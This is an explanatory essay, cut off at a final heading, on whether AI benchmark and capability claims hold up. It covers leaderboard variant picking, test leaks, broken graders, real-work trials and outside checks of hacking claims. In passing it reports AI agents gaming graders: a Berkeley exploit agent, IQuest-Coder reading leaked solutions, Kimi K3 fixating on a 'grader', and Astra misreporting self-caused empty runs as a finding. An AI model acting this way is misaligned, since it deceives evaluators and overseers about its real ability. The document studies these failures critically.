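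Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the errors do, the best of 27 will score about 31 points above the average variant, and half of that gain will be real. A company that releases this variant gives its customers a better model, at least by the standards of LMArena's voters. The 27 private tests therefore do not prove that Llama 4's score was mostly luck. The other variants' scores would help to settle that, but they are not public.

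The study's lead authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their count of private variants and their experiment with identical models are more convincing than their simulation. They report the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends publishing the score of every variant that a developer enters and limiting each developer to, for example, three at once. It accepts that private testing has legitimate uses, since the public can try models in development without knowing whose they are. If every score had to be published, some developers would probably stop entering early versions. A less restrictive remedy is to collect new votes for the winning variant and publish only the score from those votes. That removes the bias from picking a lucky score, but it takes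 more of the volunteers' time, and it helps customers only if the company releases the same variant.

A developer that enters many variants also collects more of the visitors' prompts, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

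### Leaked questions

Training on similar questions is a grey area, but training on the test questions themselves is contamination, and it makes a score hard to interpret. If a share *c* of the questions leaked into the training data and the model answers all of those correctly, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, where *p* is its success rate on the rest. A model that can solve half of the questions without having seen them would score 65% if 30% had leaked. Developers can cause this without intending to cheat, because they train on huge collections of web pages and code, and people post benchmarks online.

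Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a new test modelled on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. A model that does much worse on the new questions has probably memorised some of the old ones, but it is hard to be sure the two sets are equally difficult.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) obtained more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four public base models, which have not had the further training that turns models into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark's test set, let it keep writing after it had answered, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, all of its answer options and the correct answer,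 and none of this was in the prompt.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval in this way. It wrote out problems in their original order, with the reference solutions, and copied the misspelling "examble". That is hard to explain unless it had trained on them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for a DeepSeek model and 6.7% for one from Tencent.

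Qin and colleagues then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by counting every leaked question as wrong and keeping the total number of questions unchanged. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Tencent's by 1.3. The table lists the five largest drops on single benchmarks. Its last column shows the model's accuracy on the questions that did not leak, calculated by dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions that did not leak.

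| Model and benchmark | Leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| ERNIE, OpenBookQA (basic science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| ERNIE, GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| MiMo, HumanEval (programming) | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 98% |
| ERNIE, GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

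The Anti-Hack score is harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On GPQA-Main, the leaks seem to explain ERNIE's lead. On the questions it did not reproduce, it scored 50%, about the same as DeepSeek's and MiMo's overall scores of 50.9%. But on HumanEval and OpenBookQA, it did almost as well on the questions it did not reproduce as on the leaked ones. If each of ERNIE's benchmark scores counted only the questions it did not reproduce, its average would be about 84%, still the highest of the four.

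That figure is probably too generous to ERNIE, which may have seen other questions that it did not write out. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of these questions but seldom the stored solutions, so only 6.1% counted as leaked. ERNIE's uncontaminated average could be anywhere between 69% and 84%, and these data cannot narrow that range much. The small losses of the DeepSeek and Tencent models are partly due to falsely detected leaks. About a third of each loss comes from WinoGrande, whose sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model that sees one can guess the other.

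Contamination also affects finished products. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a setting whose name was not in the instructions. The model's reasoning included the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one of its own models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

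OpenAI had an interest in discrediting a benchmark on which it competes, but it reported contamination in its own model first. It gave GPT-5 the correct answers to use in questioning the models, so the questions could have contained hints, although a second model checked for them. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the contamination added to scores. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

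Qin and colleagues found similar signs in Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On nine of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, the model stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on one. On a choral harmony task, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests used. This is weaker evidence than ERNIE's copied misspelling, because an automatic judge made the counts and some of the rules may have been guessable. Textbooks give typical vocal ranges, for example.

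The researchers also compared models' scores on coding tasks with their scores on altered versions from a benchmark called MaxxBench. On 89 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have been over-trained on the familiar versions, or the altered tasks may just be harder. Giving both versions to programmers who had seen neither would help distinguish these explanations.

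Keeping the questions secret is the standard remedy, but then outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced o3, and their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was only verbal. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find mistakes in the questions.

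Another remedy is to set unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

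A full run of the test can cost up to $20,400 per model, and the test is too hard to distinguish between weaker models that all score zero. It also becomes less useful as its problems are solved, and Epoch AI reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of them. As of late October, no model Epoch AI had tested had training data recent enough to include a solution, but future models will.

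### Faulty questions and exploitable graders

Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath's first version through an AI-assisted review, which had flagged about a third of the problems by May 2026. The figure rose to 42% after human checks. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Epoch AI's corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on the aggregator site backlist. But comparing a new model's score on the corrected test with an old model's score on the faulty one can exaggerate progress. According to backlist's summary of a commentator's post, when the maintainers of Terminal-Bench fixed 31% of its tasks, every model's score rose by six to 12 points even though none of the models had improved.

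Faulty questions can also reveal memorisation. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). If all 82 were impossible to solve from the instructions alone, solving the other 418 would give a score of 84%, and a higher score would suggest luck or prior knowledge of the answers.

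OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests reject good solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them all must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, but those that depended on lax tests or on guessing an unstated requirement are poor evidence of skill.

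Tests of agents have another weakness, because an agent can act on the computer that grades it. A team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit the grading of eight well-known benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing program that automates this kind of search by scanning a benchmark for flaws and then trying to get the highest possible score without doing the work.

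These attacks prove that a perfect score on such a benchmark need not reflect any ability. They do not show that the models on the leaderboards got their scores this way, since the researchers set out to cheat. But ordinary agents do sometimes take a shortcut that a careless tester leaves open. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, and its score attracted a lot of attention before a developer noticed that the test environment still contained the project's later history. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported that the model had read the solutions there.

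Training may make a repeatable score more likely to overstate ability by teaching models to think about how they will be graded. LatchBio, a biology software company, used its own biology tasks to test Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3. The company's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model often mentioned a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and spent much of its reasoning on what the test's author wanted. K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on the biology tasks, although its advertised coding scores matched those of much stronger models. Biology and coding are different skills, so the shortfall alone does not prove that the coding scores were inflated.

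Benchmark owners can reduce these problems by sealing the test environment, reading the agents' logs and checking that doing nothing earns no points. Few seem to do all of this. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang applied a 43-item checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. Seven also failed the checks on whether a passing result means that the agent did the task. One of the ten, WebArena, relies partly on a language model as a judge, and that model missed the error in "45 + 8 = 63".

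Checking a benchmark thoroughly takes a lot of work. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Even then, the human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, while the AI-assisted review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests for AI models instead of adapting old software projects. That should produce clearer instructions and fairer grading, but it means paying skilled people to write every task, and to write more once models have seen the first set.

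## Does a good test result carry over to real work?

A model can score well without cheating, on sound questions it has never seen, and still do badly at the job the test resembles. Test questions tend to be short and precise, and a program often marks the answers. But a client who wants a promotional video gives a vague brief, expects several files that fit together, and watches the result before deciding whether to pay. Many people also use AI as a helper, so the outcome depends partly on how well they explain the task and how many of the model's mistakes they catch.

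A job's length alone can sharply lower the success rate. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 30-step job without a mistake about 40% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than this, but a test made of single steps does not measure that ability.

An AI tool's test score can differ from its results at work because the cases are different, people measure success differently, or a person is using the tool. Few studies change only one of these at a time, so most gaps are hard to explain fully.

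### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test agents on complete jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare what it delivers with the freelancer's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

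Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Some agents delivered corrupt or empty files, and others skipped parts of the instructions. Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents were already good at writing reports and solving software problems, and contrasted these with jobs that involve complex tools and ambiguous requirements.

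The rate has risen quickly since then. The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
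| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise reflects a stronger harness as well as better models. In the mid-2026 round, according to The Decoder, agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a virtual computer and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. CAIS changed the models and the harness together, so its figures do not show how much each contributed.

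The 41.3% is Anthropic's figure for its own model, run at high effort. With 240 projects, the standard error is about three points, so chance does not explain a 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 and Astra. But the result does not mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need a conversation with the client, and the projects an agent completes may be the shorter and simpler ones.

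Even so, the difference between 2.5% and 41.3% matters a lot to a client. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, and the client tries an agent first and hires the freelancer only if the agent fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the attempt saves $5 on average, which is probably worth less than the time spent checking the result. At 41.3%, it saves about $83. The client still has to recognise a bad result, which is easy with an empty file and harder with an architectural drawing.

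A higher rate on hard projects may also make little difference to people with easy ones. Fable 5.2 has nearly double the rate of Opus 5.5, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks it won't be appreciably better "for a thousand household uses". On that view, the stronger model is worth having mainly for long or difficult tasks.

### One research group's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested whether AI could replace its own staff. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave several of his regular tasks to AI agents, and they failed all of them. The group then built a larger test of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the study of AI data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models received roughly the context a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt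 at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

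*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round that Epoch AI published in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

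A model can meet most requirements and still fail every task. Suppose each task has ten requirements, and the model meets each one independently 82% of the time, which is Fable 5.2's average. It would pass only 14% of tasks and have about a one-in-five chance of failing all 11. If it met each requirement 95% of the time, it would pass 60% of tasks. This calculation is only a rough guide because some requirements are much harder than others, but it suggests that the number of acceptable results could rise suddenly after a long period near zero.

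The choice of tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The result is still informative, but it does not mean that AI can do none of Epoch AI's work.

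The 17-point gap is also less certain than a gap of that size on a large benchmark, because it is an average over only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the standard error would be nine points and the gap would fall just short of statistical significance. With less variation, the gap would be well beyond what chance would explain. Epoch AI's staff graded the work by hand and may favour their house style, though employers also favour their own when they judge real work.

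Another test based on professional tasks gave the opposite ranking. The research company SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data suppliers to write 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weak results in software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Whether Astra or Fable 5.2 is better at real work seems to depend on the field.

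### The same kind of task with new cases

The effect of new cases is easier to measure when the kind of work stays the same. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The data company Mercor has extended it with its own tasks and publishes each model's score on both versions.

| Model | Original tasks | Mercor's version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
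| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 moves from last of the five models to first on the new tasks. If those tasks were simply harder, the scores would fall but the order should stay much the same. Developers may have trained the other models more heavily on public tasks of this kind, or some of the public tasks may have leaked into those models' training data. The new tasks may also happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor also sells data to AI developers, so it benefits if people think that public benchmarks are out of date. The drops of 13 to 27 points are better evidence that the original scores do not carry over to similar work than of why they do not.

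Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate, but the FTC's figure was 53%, which is 45 points lower. New cases account for 24 of those points, since accuracy was 74.5% on text other than academic abstracts. The other 21 points don't reflect a loss of accuracy, because the FTC used a different measure.

A teacher who used the detector would also need to know what share of the essays it flags are machine-written. If one essay in ten is machine-written and the detector wrongly flags about 4% of the human ones, that share is only about six in ten. None of these percentages covers any chatbot text that students edit before handing it in.

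### What counts as a success

Companies that sell legal research software have made some of the boldest claims about reliability. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) quote claims by Casetext of "eliminating" hallucinations, by Thomson Reuters of "avoiding" them, and by LexisNexis of "hallucination-free" legal citations. In general, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. These products look up legal documents and give them to a language model, which is supposed to base its answer on them.

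Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the products on about 200 legal questions. They registered their plan beforehand so that they could not later choose an analysis that flattered or damaged the products. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on 33%. All three did better than the general-purpose model GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43%. Still, if errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten such questions of a tool with a 17% rate would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination.

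Part of the gap between zero and 17% comes from how hallucination is defined. Magesh and Surani counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's promise was about citations, and it could be true in the narrow sense that every cited case exists, even if the product misreported what the court decided. Few lawyers reading the advertisement would have drawn that distinction, and a real case cited for something it does not support is arguably harder to catch than an invented one.

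The choice of questions also affects how well the result carries over. Some test questions contained false premises, such as a ruling that never happened, to see whether the tool would correct them. Lawyers' own questions probably contain false premises less often, which would make the error rate lower in ordinary use. But lawyers may use such tools most in areas of law they do not know well, where they are most likely to start from a false premise.

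The best-known dispute of this kind in medicine concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, whose software runs patient records in many US hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers usually rate such a model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

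Epic had reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

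The gap in AUC depends heavily on whether hospital stays or individual predictions are scored. Wong and colleagues got 0.63 when they scored each hospital stay once, and 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, when they scored each prediction by whether sepsis began within the next four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines the same choice and reports that outside tests of Epic's first model have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, the definition of sepsis and the share of patients who have it also strongly affect these measures. So the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't necessarily mean that the model worked worse in Michigan than where Epic tested it.

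The per-stay figure is still more relevant to a hospital. Sepsis is easier to predict four hours ahead than a day ahead, but four hours ahead, doctors may already suspect it. Wong and colleagues found that only 183 of the 2,552 patients (7%) were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time by their doctors. Most of the model's correct alerts would therefore not have changed the treatment, and AUC does not measure this.

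Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The low end of that range is just below the highest AUC Epic had previously claimed. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were still false because sepsis is uncommon. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else, about 22% of its alerts will be correct. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients and to silence some of the alerts.

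### When people use the tool

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, but a software company needs to know how much its programmers gain from using one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure this. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and they listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

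The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

At the time, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve 62% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified without help. The two results are compatible. A fix counts as a success on the benchmark if it passes the tests, whereas these developers also cared about style, documentation and how a change fitted into a large project that they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent time writing instructions, waiting and reading code that they then threw away. Experienced developers also work fast without AI, so it had little time to save. The trial differed from the benchmark in its tasks, its measure of success and how people used the AI, so it cannot show how much each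 difference contributed to the gap.

The trial also casts doubt on user testimonials about time saved, which companies often use to sell AI. If experienced users can be wrong by 39 minutes in 100 about their own work, even sincere testimonials are unreliable. People may notice the tedious typing the AI spares them more than the time they spend checking its output.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as current. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

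METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without it. For example, if AI cut the time spent on submitted tasks by 4%, but developers held back a fifth of their work, on which AI would have halved the time, the true saving would be about 13%.

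Time was also hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and one never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

One way to avoid the refusals is to let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, working 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone did the same task, differences in task choice cannot explain the result. But a program's running time is unusually easy to measure, and the pilot does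 not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

Faster work is not necessarily more valuable. A manager might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, even if only one was needed. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In later METR work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

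### How quickly a figure goes out of date

On 8 November 2026 a reader commented under the October post by Hong and colleagues that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had scored 2.5%. That was correct for October 2025, but CAIS had already published 15.8%, and Anthropic announced 41.3% the next day. Anyone who relied on the comment would have underestimated the best available model's score by a factor of 16.

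Careful tests of real work are especially likely to go out of date, because they take a long time. Becker and colleagues published their results in July 2025, soon after their trial ended, but people kept citing the 19% slowdown long after the developers had changed tools. An automated benchmark can produce a score for a new model within days. Hospitals and law firms may have to choose between a recent score on an artificial test and an old result from work like their own.

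An old result can still be useful if it explains why a tool failed. Wong and colleagues' AUC does not describe Epic's second model, but their question about whether doctors already know by the time an alert comes applies equally to the new version. The 17% and 33% that Magesh and Surani measured are sound figures for products on sale in 2024. A law firm choosing software in December 2026 would do better to apply their method to questions from its own cases than to quote their percentages.

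## How do outsiders check a claim, and how independent are they?

Outsiders can check a developer's benchmark score fairly easily when they can buy the model and run the benchmark themselves. Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were harder to check. Anthropic announced this language model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model dangerously good at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations got access, with up to $100 million in free usage. Most doubters could not try the model, and no single benchmark covered the claim.

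To check the claim, outsiders restated it precisely, found a baseline, held the budget fixed, identified which version of the model each tester had, and stated the uncertainty. This procedure suits most capability claims.

### Restating the claim and finding a baseline

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together, finding flaws in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack (exploit development). An attacker needs both, whereas a defender mostly needs to find the flaws and know which are serious. A model could improve greatly at one skill and hardly at all at the other. There were plenty of benchmarks for exploit development, but on tests of finding flaws in source code, the best models already scored close to the maximum.

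Anthropic called Mythos Preview "a leap". Models had been getting better at hacking for years, so a record score alone does not prove that claim. To test it, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared the model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. If the trend is *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the date in months, a model with an index score of *s* is (*s* − *a* − *bt*)/*b* months ahead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier trend would have reached its score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

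The index is not wholly independent of the developers. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources, one of which is Anthropic's own test of attacks on financial contracts, whose results Anthropic reported itself. Most of the benchmarks allow one attempt per task, but Anthropic's contract test allows eight and some of OpenAI's tests allow 12 or 16. These differences matter less if each benchmark treats all models alike.

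Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. ExploitGym, which contains 898 real flaws, estimates that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test demands. Epoch AI set the maximum at 65% and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. Readers should expect a check like this whenever an analyst has had to guess a number.

Newer and harder tests showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in exploit development. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because the two scored similarly on some benchmarks, but both models were close to the maximum on many of those.

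### Holding the budget fixed

To check the claim about finding flaws, Epoch AI had to rely on evidence from after the launch. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

That is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. If the organisations spent five times as much as before and found 3.6 times as many flaws, they found fewer flaws per dollar. Without knowing how much they spent on such searches before April, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra spending. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely.

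The partners' own reports are not independent either. Anthropic gave the partners free usage, so Epoch AI advises against treating them as neutral. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, offered a better baseline because its developers had already searched it with several other AI tools. On the blog that carries *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, described what Mythos Preview added. Anthropic's programme had offered him access that never arrived, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted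 one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", although he stressed that he could speak for only one program.

Earlier AI tools had searched curl first and taken the easy bugs, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months. A common defence of Mythos Preview, that little was left to find, is only partly convincing. Stenberg later wrote that curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce in its next release, with half of the release cycle still to go. Unless the developers had already fixed most of the others by the time of the scan, Mythos Preview missed them. It also had only one scan, and nobody has reported how many flaws ten scans would have found.

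AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security software, ran the best-known replication. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, described giving small, cheap models the code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that had only 3.6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each word) and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Most of them failed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, but one small model explained it fully.

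The main objection is that AISLE had already isolated the relevant code. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a large program, while the small models only had to recognise it in a short extract. Fort acknowledges this, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search before it used the model.

That argument holds only if the models rarely raise false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed, and a model always flags the flawed one but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Its user would have to read about 1,000 false alarms to find one real flaw. A reader of Fort's article suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, so AISLE ran six models on it three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. The test was hard because the repaired code closely resembles the flawed version, but security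 teams need models that can make this kind of judgement.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test closer to Anthropic's conditions. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five other models the whole files that contained the two flaws and let each model try eight times per file. None fully identified either flaw, though GPT-5.4 partly explained the FreeBSD one in two of its eight attempts. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function containing the flaw.

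Even this did not settle the matter, because results can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On the OpenBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, another company, Vidoc Security, got the same model to reproduce the flaw in all three runs with an open coding agent. So part of Mythos Preview's apparent advantage probably came from its harness.

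Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, as were earlier models. It thinks the newer model is better mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Cloudflare also reported few false alarms. The curl result is mixed. Stenberg saw hardly any false alarms among the report's 20 or so ordinary bugs, but he rejected four of the five supposed vulnerabilities.

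### Which version, and how sure?

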